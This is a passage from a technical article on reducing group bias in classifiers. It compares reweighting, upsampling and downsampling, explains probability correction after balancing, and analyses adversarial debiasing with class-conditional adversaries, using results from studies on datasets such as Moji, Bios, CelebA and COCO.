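If all gradients are equally long, this is positive whenever the weights differ from 1, so reweighting is noisier. For nurses in Bios, the average weight is 1 but the average squared weight is 3.0, so reweighting triples the expected squared length. About one in ten batches of 512 contains no male nurses, while others contain five, each counted 5.46 times. Upsampling supplies male nurses more steadily and gives each one normal weight.

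Late in training, reweighting can instead have lower variance than upsampling. If the model already fits the male nurses almost perfectly, their gradients are close to zero, so their large weights hardly matter. Reweighting still shrinks the gradients of the female nurses, which lowers the variance.

### When the model memorises the small subgroups

Large networks can fit every training example, which can make weighting the examples irrelevant. Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each, and weighted the classes in ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The class weights strongly affected the predictions early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared for most ratios. On average, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, compared with 78% of models that differed only in their random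 starting point.

The mathematics of the loss function explains why. Once a model classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its outputs. Let $m_i$ be the distance of example $i$ from the decision boundary and $s$ the scale of the outputs. In a two-class problem, the loss is then roughly $e^{-s m_i}$, and the weighted loss is

$$w_i\, e^{-s m_i} = e^{-s\left(m_i - \frac{\ln w_i}{s}\right)} .$$

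A weight therefore acts as if it moved the example closer to the boundary by $(\ln w_i)/s$. For a weight of 256 this is $5.5/s$, which shrinks towards zero as $s$ grows. In linear models, the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples of each class, however many copies of them there are, so upsampling loses its effect in the same way as reweighting. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal analysis that extends to deep networks.

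Byrd and Lipton weighted classes, not protected groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) studied subgroups in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. They trained networks of different widths to predict whether a person was blond, using CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Blond men were the smallest of the four subgroups, at under 1% of the training data. Training was reweighted so that all four subgroups counted equally. On test data, the smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the subgroup with the highest error rate. Large networks made no errors on the training data but misclassified over 60% of their worst subgroup in testing.

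They attribute this to training's tendency to find the solution that requires the least memorisation. A network can use gender as its main clue and memorise the few blond men as exceptions. If it uses hair color instead, it must memorise photographs from every subgroup in which hair color is hard to see. When blond men are rare, using gender requires less memorisation. Weighting the examples does not change the number of exceptions, but downsampling removes most of the people for whom gender worked as a shortcut. A large network trained on a balanced 3.4% of the photographs misclassified only 15.1% of the worst subgroup. Its average error was 11.1%, about the same as the 11.3% of the smallest network, which was trained on all the data.

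*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) gives a different theoretical reason to discard data. A larger group usually contains more extreme examples. If the boundary depends on the examples nearest to it, these extreme examples can push the boundary towards the smaller group. The paper proves that equal group sizes can reduce the worst group's error when extreme values are common.

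### What prevents the loss of the benefit

Regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions, helps in some forms. An L2 penalty on large parameters limits the scale $s$, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored part of the weights' effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network, also did this, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. However, the strength of the L2 penalty partly determines how much the weights matter, so a developer can no longer set the balance through the weights alone. Sagawa and colleagues also found that strong L2 regularisation in large networks improved the worst subgroup's results but reduced average accuracy.

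Early stopping ends training before the model memorises the repeated examples. Idrissi and colleagues selected both the training settings and the stopping point by validation accuracy on the worst subgroup. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and dataset and ran each combination five times. Besides CelebA, they used Waterbirds (land and water birds on matching or mismatched backgrounds), MultiNLI (the logical relation between two sentences) and CivilComments (toxic online comments). They balanced all subgroups to equal size, and obtained these accuracies on the worst subgroup:

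| Dataset | No balancing (%) | Upsampling (%) | Downsampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 79.7 | 84.3 | 85.6 |
| Waterbirds | 85.5 | 87.6 | 89.1 |
| MultiNLI | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.9 |
| CivilComments | 61.3 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Average | 73.5 | 78.4 | 78.8 |

With careful early stopping, upsampling was almost as good as downsampling. The researchers still recommend trying downsampling first, because it is faster, depends less on regularisation and remains stable in long training runs.

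*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) reports experiments that balanced the classes but not the protected groups, and trained image models and BERT without early stopping until they fitted the data almost perfectly. On CelebA, this took about three times as many updates as usual. With both upsampling and reweighting, accuracy on the worst subgroup collapsed on CelebA and CivilComments, sometimes to no better than without balancing. Well-timed early stopping appeared to reduce the drop.

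Downsampling had a different weakness in Waterbirds, where land birds photographed over water are a small subgroup of a large class. Cutting that class to about a third of its size left even fewer of them, and accuracy on the worst subgroup fell. The paper therefore proposes removing part of the larger class and upsampling the smaller one to close the remaining difference. This mixture did best on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

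The risk also depends on how much of the network a developer trains. Han and colleagues kept DeepMoji fixed and trained only a small network on its representations, with early stopping. When they enlarged that network from 0.8 to 2.9 million parameters, the balanced model's accuracy stayed at about 74% and its TPR gap fell only from 21.5 to 20.9 points.

Tan and colleagues compared the methods on BERT models in which they trained all the layers. They built six text datasets with the same skew as Moji and reversed it in the test data. In three datasets the groups were sources of text, such as two hospitals. In the other three they were patient sex, whether a comment mentioned Black people, and whether a text was fiction. The table shows accuracy for whichever group the model classified worse, averaged over three datasets:

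| Method | Groups defined by source (%) | Groups defined by attribute (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 57 | 38 |
| Upsampling | 64 | 56 |
| Downsampling | 65 | 62 |
| Mixup | 58 | 39 |
| LISA | 62 | 60 |

Downsampling beat upsampling on four datasets and tied on two. One tie was on a set of clinical notes with only about 1,300 training examples, of which downsampling would have kept about 520. A pretrained model may need few examples to learn such a task. BERT is a small language model by current standards, so these results do not settle which method is best for larger ones.

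Mixup and LISA are forms of augmentation, which varies the training examples so that the model does not see identical copies. Mixup blends random pairs of examples and barely helped. LISA chooses pairs that share a class but not a group, or a group but not a class, and performed almost as well as downsampling. Tan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that LISA may help mainly because its choice of pairs balances the data. Augmentation may therefore be a useful addition to balancing, but there is little evidence here that it can replace balancing.

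Downsampling is therefore a good first choice when even the smallest subgroup has enough examples. When a subgroup is very small, like the 88 female rappers in Bios, upsampling with early stopping or the mixture method wastes less data.

### Whether accuracy rises or falls

Removing the protected group as a clue to the class can raise or lower accuracy, depending on the population the model is used on. Among the nurses and surgeons in Bios, guessing "nurse" for every woman and "surgeon" for every man would be right 88% of the time, so using gender makes a model more accurate on populations with that skew. If men and women were equally common in both occupations, the same rule would be right only half the time, and using gender would make the model less accurate.

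In Han and colleagues' experiments, balancing by reweighting raised accuracy from 71.6% to 74.0% on Moji, whose test set has no skew. Balancing by downsampling lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 79.4% on Bios, whose test set is skewed.

Downsampling also removes information. On Moji it kept only 40,000 of the 100,000 tweets and reached 71.9% accuracy, about two points less than reweighting. Removing the skew improved accuracy, but discarding data cancelled most of the gain. The two-point difference is only a rough estimate of the accuracy lost by discarding data, since the researchers tuned the two methods separately.

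On Bios, downsampling discarded 86% of the biographies, so the 2.9-point loss combines the effects of the missing gender clue and the missing data. The reweighted model doesn't help separate them because there are doubts about its training settings. A better control would be a model trained on 37,000 randomly chosen biographies with the original skew. The drop from the full-data model to this one would measure the effect of discarding data, and any further drop to the balanced model would measure the effect of losing the clue.

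*Fairness-aware Class Imbalanced Learning* (Subramanian, Rahimi and colleagues, 2021) provides further evidence for the direction of the change. They used tweets from the same source as Moji and tested on data without skew. As the share of the more common dialect in each class of the training data rose from 50% to 80%, an ordinary model's macro F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.72.

Tan and colleagues' results suggest that when the skew changes, upsampling helps mainly by stopping the model from giving one group systematically higher scores than the other. They measured how well each model ranked positive examples above negative ones, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. On the attribute datasets, upsampling raised the average from 0.51 to 0.65 when they ranked everyone together, but only from 0.69 to 0.70 when they ranked each group separately. Upsampling therefore did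 little to help the model distinguish the classes within a group.

A developer can estimate accuracy for a different population without collecting a new test set. If group $g$ makes up a share $q_{g|y}$ of class $y$ in that population,

$$\text{Accuracy} = \sum_y P(y) \sum_g q_{g|y}\,\text{TPR}_{y,g} .$$

In the first section's made-up table of nurses and surgeons, the classifier's overall accuracy is 82%. It would be 72.5% with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation. The formula assumes that only the proportions change, and that male nurses' biographies, for example, remain like those in the test set.

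### Correcting the predicted probabilities

Predicted probabilities are *calibrated* if events given a probability of 20% happen about 20% of the time. A model trained on balanced data is at best calibrated for a population with those artificial proportions. If balancing changed the class sizes, a *prior correction* can restore the real ones. Let $\tilde{P}$ denote probabilities under the balanced data. Then

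$$P_{\text{corrected}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \tilde{P}(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(y)}{\tilde{P}(y)},$$

where the results for all classes must be rescaled to add up to 1. In Yalcin and colleagues' bank data, joint balance raises the share of fraud from 1.1% to 50%. The correction multiplies the odds of fraud by $0.011/0.989$, or about 0.011:

| Predicted probability of fraud | Corrected probability |
|---|---|
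| 50% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 99% | 52% |

The correction doesn't change the ranking of the records, but it can greatly change which ones the bank investigates. If the bank investigated only records with a corrected probability above 50%, it would ignore every record the model originally scored below 98.9% and might again miss most fraud. It should choose a threshold based on the costs of missed fraud and false alarms.

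This correction restores the class sizes but keeps the groups equal within each class. In theory, joint balance followed by the correction gives the same probabilities as within-class balance. Neither method's probabilities are calibrated for the real population, because both methods remove the real association between class and group.

Restoring that skew requires dividing by the subgroup's weight:

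$$P(y \mid x, g) \;\propto\; \frac{\tilde{P}(y \mid x, g)}{w(y,g)} .$$

Suppose "nurse" and "surgeon" are the only possible occupations, and a model trained with within-class balance gives them equal probabilities for a biography. With the Bios weights, the corrected probability of "nurse" is 10% if the person is a man and 86% if a woman. These probabilities may be accurate for the real population, but the correction makes gender evidence of occupation again and would tend to bring back the TPR gap that balancing had reduced. A developer who wants equal TPRs should therefore correct only for the class sizes.

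Both formulas assume that the model's predictions fully reflect the balanced proportions. If the model has memorised its training data and the weights have lost their effect, as in Byrd and Lipton's long training runs, the correction would remove a shift that is no longer there and could make calibration worse. Developers should compare predicted probabilities with actual frequencies on the untouched validation data before and after applying the correction. After a correction for class sizes alone, they should weight the validation examples so that the groups count equally within each class, because the corrected probabilities should hold for that population.

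## How skew between class and group changes what the adversary learns

Balancing the training data changes both the classifier's task and the adversary's. In skewed data, the class (here, occupation) is evidence of the group (gender), so a representation that predicts occupation well also reveals something about gender. An adversary therefore pushes the model to hide occupation along with gender. Balancing removes this conflict between predicting occupation and hiding gender, but a standard adversary can then fail to detect differences between groups within a class.

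### The training procedure

The part of the main network that turns an input $x$ into the representation $h$ is called the *encoder*. The classifier and the adversary both work from $h$. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, Han and colleagues write the standard objective as

$$\min_{\text{encoder, classifier}}\ \max_{\text{adversary}}\ L(y,\hat{y}) - \lambda\, L(g,\hat{g}),$$

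where $L$ is the usual logarithmic loss. The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so the adversary maximises the expression by predicting the group as well as it can. The classifier affects only the first term. The encoder affects both, and must help the classifier while hindering the adversary.

Most implementations train all three at once with a *gradient reversal layer*, which *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced for a related problem. The layer sits between the encoder and the adversary. It passes $h$ on unchanged, but multiplies the gradient that comes back by $-\lambda$:

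```
for each batch of inputs x with classes y and groups g:
    h = encoder(x)
    class_loss = loss(classifier(h), y)
    group_loss = loss(adversary(reverse(h, lambda)), g)
    update all three networks to reduce class_loss + group_loss
```

The adversary improves using the ordinary gradient, while the encoder receives the reversed gradient, which changes it in the direction that makes the adversary worse. Developers can also alternate the updates. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) first updates the encoder and classifier while the adversary stays fixed, then updates the adversary.

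At $\lambda = 0$, the encoder ignores the adversary. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) varied $\lambda$ on the Moji dataset. As $\lambda$ rose from 0.01 to about 1, the gaps between dialects narrowed and accuracy rose for both dialects. Above about 16, the model became more biased again. According to *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), adversarial updates converge to a saddle point, where neither the encoder nor the adversary can improve by changing alone. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found adversarial training "often touchy", because poor settings make it diverge quickly.

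### Three variants

Gradient reversal rewards the encoder for making the adversary wrong, which is not quite the same as removing information. If an adversary gets the group wrong every time, reversing its answers gives the group perfectly. The *uniform-confusion loss* instead rewards the encoder when the adversary gives every group the same probability. If $q_g$ is the probability for group $g$, the encoder minimises

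$$-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_g \log q_g .$$

With two groups, this loss is 0.69 when both probabilities are 0.5 and 1.20 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, regardless of the person's true group. Equal probabilities are a sensible target if the groups are equally common. If one group made up 90% of the data, an adversary with no information about a person would give that group a probability of 0.9, and minimizing the loss would still change the encoder. Judging from the formula, this variant seems better suited to balanced data.

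Zhang and colleagues address another problem, which is that the update for the classification task can help the adversary. Let $u$ be the gradient of the task loss and $v$ the gradient of the adversary's loss, both with respect to the model's parameters. Instead of $u$ alone, they use

$$u - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}\, v - \alpha\, v ,$$

where $\alpha$ plays the role of $\lambda$. The middle term removes the part of the task gradient that lies along the adversary's gradient. Suppose the task gradient is (3, 4), the adversary's is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 1. Plain subtraction gives (2, 4). Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction, which lowers the adversary's loss and so helps it. With the projection, the result is (−1, 4), and the step raises the adversary's loss while still lowering the task loss. The open-source library Fairlearn offers this method, and Fairlearn's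 *Adversarial Mitigation* describes it for users.

Zhang and colleagues attach the adversary to the model's output, while Madras and colleagues attach it to the representation, because an adversary given the representation can compute anything it could compute from the output, and more.

A single adversary may find only some of the information that reveals the protected group. Several adversaries can find more, but in their work on diverse adversaries, Han and colleagues found that adversaries with different random initializations tend to learn much the same thing, so they added a penalty for similarity. The penalty for each pair of adversaries is proportional to $\lVert A_i^{\top} A_j \rVert_F^2$, the sum of the squared entries of the product, where $A_i$ and $A_j$ are the matrices of internal features that the two adversaries compute. It is zero when the two sets of features are orthogonal.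 The penalty needs its own weight, and too large a weight prevents the adversaries from learning to predict the group.

### Separating the two sources of group information

All these adversaries use whatever information about the group the representation contains. *Mutual information*, written $I(A;B)$, measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$, in bits. It is zero only when the two are independent. Write $H$ for the representation, $Y$ for the class and $G$ for the group. The information that $H$ and $Y$ together give about $G$ can be added up in either order:

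$$I(Y;G) + I(H;G \mid Y) = I(H;G) + I(Y;G \mid H).$$

Rearranging gives the quantity available to the adversary:

$$I(H;G) = I(Y;G) + I(H;G \mid Y) - I(Y;G \mid H).$$

The first term on the right is the skew in the data. The second is the information the representation carries about the group among people of the same class, for example from the word "husband" in a nurse's biography. The third is the information about the group that the true class would still add if the representation were already known.

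If the representation determines the class, the third term is zero. The second cannot be negative, so

$$I(H;G) \ge I(Y;G).$$

No encoder can reduce the adversary's information below the skew unless it also discards information about the class.

In Moji's training data, 80% of happy tweets are in African-American English and 80% of sad tweets are in Standard American English. An adversary that knows only the sentiment can therefore guess the dialect correctly 80% of the time. The two dialects are equally common, so uncertainty about the dialect starts at 1 bit. Knowing the sentiment reduces it to

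$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722 \text{ bits}.$$

| Training data | Accuracy on dialect from sentiment alone | $I(Y;G)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Original Moji | 80% | 0.278 bits |
| After within-class balance | 50% | 0 bits |

For the nurses and surgeons in Bios, the corresponding figures before balancing are 88% and about 0.47 bits.

### The conflict between classifier and adversary in skewed data

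Real representations do not determine the class completely, especially with labels as noisy as Moji's, so the inequality overstates what an adversary is guaranteed to learn. A simpler argument still works. Suppose an adversary copies the classifier's prediction and guesses African-American English for "happy" and Standard American English for "sad". The true sentiment would give the right dialect 80% of the time. Each classification error can spoil at most one of those guesses, so

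$$\text{adversary accuracy} \ge 80\% - \text{classifier error}.$$

If the classifier labels 85% of the skewed tweets correctly, an adversary can use the representation to reach at least 65% accuracy. To bring every possible adversary down to 50%, the classifier must get at least 30% of the tweets wrong.

*Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a general version of this limit that holds for every encoder and every algorithm. If a two-class classifier satisfies demographic parity, meaning that it predicts "happy" equally often for both groups, the groups' error rates add up to at least the difference between their true rates of happy tweets. In Moji, those true rates are 80% and 20%. If the classifier predicts "happy" for a share $p$ of each group, the groups' error rates are at least $|0.8 - p|$ and $|p - 0.2|$, which add up to at least 0.6. After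 balancing, the true rates are equal and the limit is zero.

Within each class, the damage is uneven across dialects. Suppose we change as few of a perfect classifier's predictions as possible so that it labels half of each dialect's tweets happy. Of every 100 tweets in African-American English, 80 are happy, so the predictions for 30 of those must change to sad. Of every 100 in Standard American English, 80 are sad, so the predictions for 30 of those must change to happy. The classifier now correctly labels 62.5% of happy tweets in African-American English and all of those in Standard American English. Its TPR gap has risen from zero to 37.5 points, in the opposite direction to the original skew.

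A moderate adversary weight can still help, because an ordinary classifier starts with a gap in the direction of the skew, and pressure towards demographic parity reduces that gap before reversing it. The reversal may partly explain why very large weights increased bias on Moji, though unstable training could also be a cause.

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami et al., 2019) illustrates the conflict with a loan application. An applicant whose employment history includes "nurse" is probably a woman, but the bank also needs to know the applicant's occupation. An encoder that hides every clue to gender must hide the occupation too. In the paper's experiments with color and grayscale images of objects, adversarial training made color images harder to tell from grayscale ones, but it also made the object classes harder to separate.

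The adversary's accuracy can also mislead a developer about what the encoder has removed. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) trained models to recognise contradictions between sentences. The attribute to hide was the presence of negation words, and they varied how often it matched the class. After adversarial training, accuracy on the attribute remained above 50%, and it was higher when the match rate was higher. They expected this, because features that identify a contradiction also help to predict negation when the two occur together. But a model that still uses negation could produce the same accuracy.

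They prove that this ambiguity can occur even when the adversary can do no better than guess. In their example, the original features are one number for profession and one for gender, and the encoder must combine them into a single number. Using profession alone and mixing in some gender both allow perfect classification of professions and leave the adversary at 50% accuracy. The mixed version separates the professions by a wider margin, so training leads the encoder to it. The proof assumes fixed original features, linear layers on top of them, and a correlation between profession and gender among the examples nearest the decision boundary. Balancing the whole dataset does not guarantee balance among those few examples, so it may not prevent this failure.

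### Group differences that a standard adversary misses

After within-class balancing, $I(Y;G)$ is zero and the identity becomes

$$I(H;G) = I(H;G \mid Y) - I(Y;G \mid H).$$

If the representation determines the class, the last term is also zero, and the adversary has exactly the group information that exists within classes, which is usually more than none. Han and colleagues point out in *Balancing out Bias* that groups use language differently, so balancing the numbers does not make their texts alike. Wang and colleagues found that such information can arise without any skew. They trained a network to recognise objects using only color images, and a linear classifier trained on the network's features could then tell color images from grayscale ones with 82% accuracy.

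If the representation does not determine the class, the last term can cancel the information within classes. The extreme case is the logical operation *exclusive or* (XOR), which compares two yes-or-no facts and indicates whether exactly one is true. Let the representation be a single digit:

| | African-American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 1 | 0 |
| Sad | 0 | 1 |

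When all four subgroups are equal in size, the digit is 1 for half the tweets in each dialect, so on its own it provides 0 bits of information about dialect. If the tweet's class is also known, happy for example, the digit identifies the dialect exactly, which is 1 bit of information.

This digit would be useless for predicting sentiment, but a useful classifier can have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Suppose it has these rates of correct prediction on balanced data:

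| | African-American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 90% | 60% |
| Sad | 90% | 60% |

It labels half the tweets in each dialect happy: (90% + 10%)/2 for the first and (60% + 40%)/2 for the second. An adversary that receives only the prediction can therefore predict dialect with at most 50% accuracy, even though the TPR gap is 30 points in both classes.

A classifier that defeats this adversary can have only this kind of gap. If the classes are equal in size and the predictions satisfy demographic parity, the gap between dialects for happy tweets must equal the gap for sad ones, including its sign. The model cannot show the typical effect of skew, which is to favour one dialect for "happy" and the other for "sad", but it can still make more errors on one dialect in both classes. On balanced data, a standard adversary therefore discourages the model from using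 dialect as a clue to sentiment, but it may not correct a model that is less accurate on one dialect.

The identity also limits how much group information the adversary can miss. When the representation gives the adversary no information about the group, the group information within classes equals $I(Y;G \mid H)$, which cannot exceed the uncertainty about the class that remains given the representation. This limit is low for an accurate model and higher for noisy data such as Moji.

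### Adversaries that take the class into account

An adversary can detect these differences if it compares the groups separately within each class. This requires the true classes, which are available during training. The finished model does not need them because developers discard the adversary after training.

The simplest approach is to restrict the adversary's training data to one class. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) explains that training the adversary on both classes pushes the model towards demographic parity, while training it only on the advantaged class pushes the model towards equal opportunity. For example, if the adversary is trained only on people who repaid their loans, the representation may still differ between groups among people who defaulted.

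To cover every class, Zhang and colleagues give the adversary the true class along with the model's prediction. In the example with rates of 90% and 60%, a prediction of "happy" is evidence of African-American English if the tweet is happy and of Standard American English if it is sad. A linear adversary that receives the class as one extra input cannot represent this reversal, because it must give the prediction the same weight in both classes. Zhang and colleagues also supply the prediction multiplied by each class indicator, so the weight can differ between classes. With these inputs, the adversary would predict the dialect correctly 65% of the time in this example.

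Madras and colleagues prove that the score of the best possible adversary with access to the class is an upper limit on a classifier's unfairness. For each class, they add the shares of the two groups that the adversary identifies correctly and subtract 1, so guessing scores zero, and then they sum the scores across classes. The best possible adversary scores at least as high as the sum of the classifier's error-rate gaps, because it could copy the classifier's predictions and reverse them in one class. In the example, both are 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. If the best possible adversary scores zero, every classifier built on the representation satisfies equalized odds. A zero score from a weaker adversary does not guarantee this, because that adversary may have missed information in the representation.

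*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) trains a separate adversary for each of two classes to tell the groups apart within that class. With the 28 occupations in Bios, this design would need 28 adversaries, and the one for rappers would have only 88 women to learn from.

The *augmented discriminator*, from *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, shares part of the work between classes. It transforms the representation $h$ of an example in class $y$ into

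$$h^a = s(h) + p_y(h),$$

and predicts the group from $h^a$. The network $s$ is the same for every class, while each class has its own network $p_y$. Clues such as "husband" can be learned once by the shared network, and the class-specific networks can handle clues whose meaning depends on the occupation. This might help with rare classes, although Han and colleagues designed the method to represent the link between class and group, not to save data.

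All these designs aim to reduce $I(H;G \mid Y)$, which does not include the skew. On the original Moji data, an adversary that is given the sentiment label can predict dialect with 80% accuracy however well the encoder hides dialect, and its loss cannot rise above 0.722 bits if it has learned the link between sentiment and dialect. Zhang and colleagues note that the adversary learns this link regardless of what the predictor does. Since the encoder cannot change the link, the link does not push the encoder to discard sentiment. A developer should therefore compare this adversary's accuracy with 80%, not 50%. After balancing, 50% is the right baseline for both kinds of adversary.

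Skew still affects how well a class-conditional adversary learns. In Bios, 91% of nurses are women, so an adversary can get a low loss on that class while learning little about the men. Madras et al. and Zhao et al. counter this by giving each subgroup equal total weight in the adversary's loss, which is the same as applying joint-balance weights to the adversary.

Giving the adversary the true class does not make training reliable, either. Zhang and colleagues found that their models still often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got better results by increasing $\alpha$ gradually, in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, while reducing the predictor's step size.

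### How the fairness criteria relate under balance

On balanced data, a classifier that satisfies equalized odds also satisfies demographic parity. To see why, split each group's predictions by true class:

$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid G=g) = \sum_y P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y,\, G=g)\; P(Y=y \mid G=g).$$

Equalized odds makes the first factor the same for every group. On balanced data, class and group are independent, so the second factor is also the same for every group. The sum is therefore equal for all groups, which is demographic parity. The reverse does not hold, because the classifier with rates of 90% and 60% satisfies demographic parity on balanced data but violates equalized odds.

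Only equalized odds carries over when the classifier is used on a skewed population. Suppose the proportions of the subgroups change but each subgroup's texts stay the same. Wang and colleagues make this assumption when they adjust a model's predictions for a new population. The first factor in the sum depends only on what the texts in a subgroup are like, so it does not change. The second factor now differs between groups, and demographic parity fails. With two classes, the difference between the groups' rates of positive predictions becomes

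$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \times |\text{difference in true rates}|,$$

where the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sad tweets that the classifier labels happy. Take a classifier that is right 80% of the time in all four Moji subgroups. On balanced data it labels half of each dialect's tweets happy. With the original skew, it does so for 68% of tweets in African-American English and 32% of those in Standard American English. The difference of 36 points is (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.6, and the TPR gap is still zero.

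Zhao and colleagues prove that this difference can never exceed the difference in true rates, which is what a perfect classifier would produce. It also follows from the formula that no useful classifier can meet both criteria on skewed data. The difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier labels happy and sad tweets "happy" equally often.

The same reasoning applies to representations. A representation that has the same distribution for both groups within every class keeps that property when the proportions change, but one that is only independent of the group overall can lose that independence. A developer who trains on balanced data for use in a skewed population therefore has good reason to use a class-conditional adversary. On natural data, the group may then be predictable from the model's representation simply because the class is.

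### What repeated examples may do to the adversary

Upsampling gives the adversary more examples of small subgroups, but the extra examples are copies. Wang and colleagues warn that exact copies make the classifier likely to overfit, and the adversary could overfit too. With joint balance on Bios, for example, each female rapper's biography appears about 52 times per pass. An adversary might learn to recognise these individual people instead of general clues to gender. Its reversed gradient would then train the encoder to make those biographies harder to recognise, with little effect on new ones.

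This is an inference from how the methods work, not a measured effect of upsampling. Elazar and Goldberg's results make it plausible, since a new classifier recovered dialect more accurately from tweets outside the adversarial training set than from those inside it. However, the encoder keeps changing during training, so the representations the adversary has to memorise keep changing too.

Beutel and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that an adversary can still work when its training examples are repeated many times. They predicted income from census records and trained the adversary on a separate, small set of examples. With 100,000 steps and batches of 32, each example in a set of 500 would be used about 6,400 times. In most cases the adversary still had a significant effect on the fairness measures in the test data. Their model had only one hidden layer with 128 units, so a large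 language model might memorise far more. A developer can check for memorisation by comparing the adversary's accuracy on training and validation examples, using the same subgroup weights for both. A large difference would suggest memorisation.

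## Using both: which part of training to balance, and what experiments found

Adversarial training uses the training examples to compute the task loss, to fit the adversary, and to compute the adversarial gradient that updates the encoder. A developer can balance the examples for each of these steps separately. An adversary fitted to skewed data still learns to infer gender from occupation, even if the classifier's data are balanced.

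### Three places to apply the weights

Let $a_i$, $b_i$ and $c_i$ be the weights of example $i$ in the three calculations. The adversary minimises

$$\sum_i b_i\, L(g_i,\hat{g}_i),$$

while the encoder and classifier minimise

$$\sum_i a_i\, L(y_i,\hat{y}_i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i c_i\, L(g_i,\hat{g}_i).$$

In ordinary adversarial training, every weight is 1. If a developer uses balanced batches for every part of training, all three weights equal $w(y,g)$ on average. With a gradient reversal layer, $b$ and $c$ must be equal, because the layer reverses the gradient of the same loss that trains the adversary. Setting them differently requires alternating updates.

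The task weights $a$ determine whether gender helps predict occupation. The fitting weights $b$ determine what the adversary uses to predict gender. The gradient weights $c$ determine whose representations the encoder changes most.

Researchers have tried several arrangements. In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that compared color and grayscale images, tested image classifiers. In *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026) trained a model to detect pneumonia.

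| Experiment | Task loss ($a$) | Adversary's fitting ($b$) | Gradient to encoder ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, adversary only | Unbalanced | Equal groups overall | Presumably the same |
| Wang and colleagues, both methods | Within-class balance | Equal groups overall, drawn from the balanced data | Presumably the same |
| Beutel and colleagues | Unbalanced | Equal groups | Equal groups |
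| *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness*, balanced adversary | Unbalanced | Within-class balance | Unbalanced |
| *Balancing out Bias*, downsampling | Within-class balance | Within-class balance | Within-class balance |
| *Balancing out Bias*, reweighting | Within-class balance on Moji, joint balance on Bios | Unbalanced | Unbalanced |
| Haupt and colleagues, both methods | Joint balance | Joint balance | Joint balance |

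None of the text experiments in the table used upsampling, and none applied loss weights in all three places.

### Balanced images with and without an adversary

Wang and colleagues compared all four combinations of balancing and adversarial training on two sets of photographs of people, COCO and imSitu. The classifiers predicted the objects in each COCO photograph and the activity in each imSitu photograph. Gender was the protected attribute.

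They measure leakage rather than TPR gaps. *Dataset leakage* is the accuracy of a separate classifier, the attacker, at predicting gender from the true labels alone. *Model leakage* is its accuracy at predicting gender from the model's outputs instead. The attackers were trained and tested on equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

A model that makes many random mistakes reveals less than the true labels do, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers therefore flipped true labels at random until they were only as accurate as the model's predictions, measured by F1. *Bias amplification* is the difference that remains:

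$$\text{amplification} = \text{model leakage} - \text{dataset leakage at the same F1}.$$

For the untreated COCO model, this is 70.46 − 60.53 = 9.93 points.

To balance the data, they removed images until men and women appeared about equally often with each label. Their adversary took its input from the network's final convolutional layer.

| Dataset | Method | Training images | Model leakage (%) | Amplification | F1 |
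|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | Neither | 22,826 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO | Balancing | 6,156 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| COCO | Adversary | 22,826 | 64.92 | 4.57 | 52.54 |
| COCO | Both | 6,156 | 54.91 | 2.51 | 38.98 |
| imSitu | Neither | 24,301 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu | Balancing | 14,684 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| imSitu | Adversary | 24,301 | 62.65 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
| imSitu | Both | 14,684 | 57.49 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

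Balancing alone did not reduce amplification. On COCO it lowered model leakage by about 7 points, but the leakage expected from the labels fell by about as much. The adversary cut amplification by more than half on both datasets while lowering F1 by only one or two points.

Wang and colleagues suggest that models rely on unlabeled features, which therefore cannot be balanced. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but unlabeled children often appear in the cooking photographs. The model may learn that children are evidence of cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across the dataset, the model will predict "cooking" too often for women. In the previous section's information identity, balancing removes $I(Y;G)$ but leaves the group information within each class.

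Another of their tests supports this explanation. They covered every person in the COCO photographs with a black box, yet model leakage was still 64.0% and amplification 5.3 points, so some of the clues to gender must have been outside the boxes or in their shapes.

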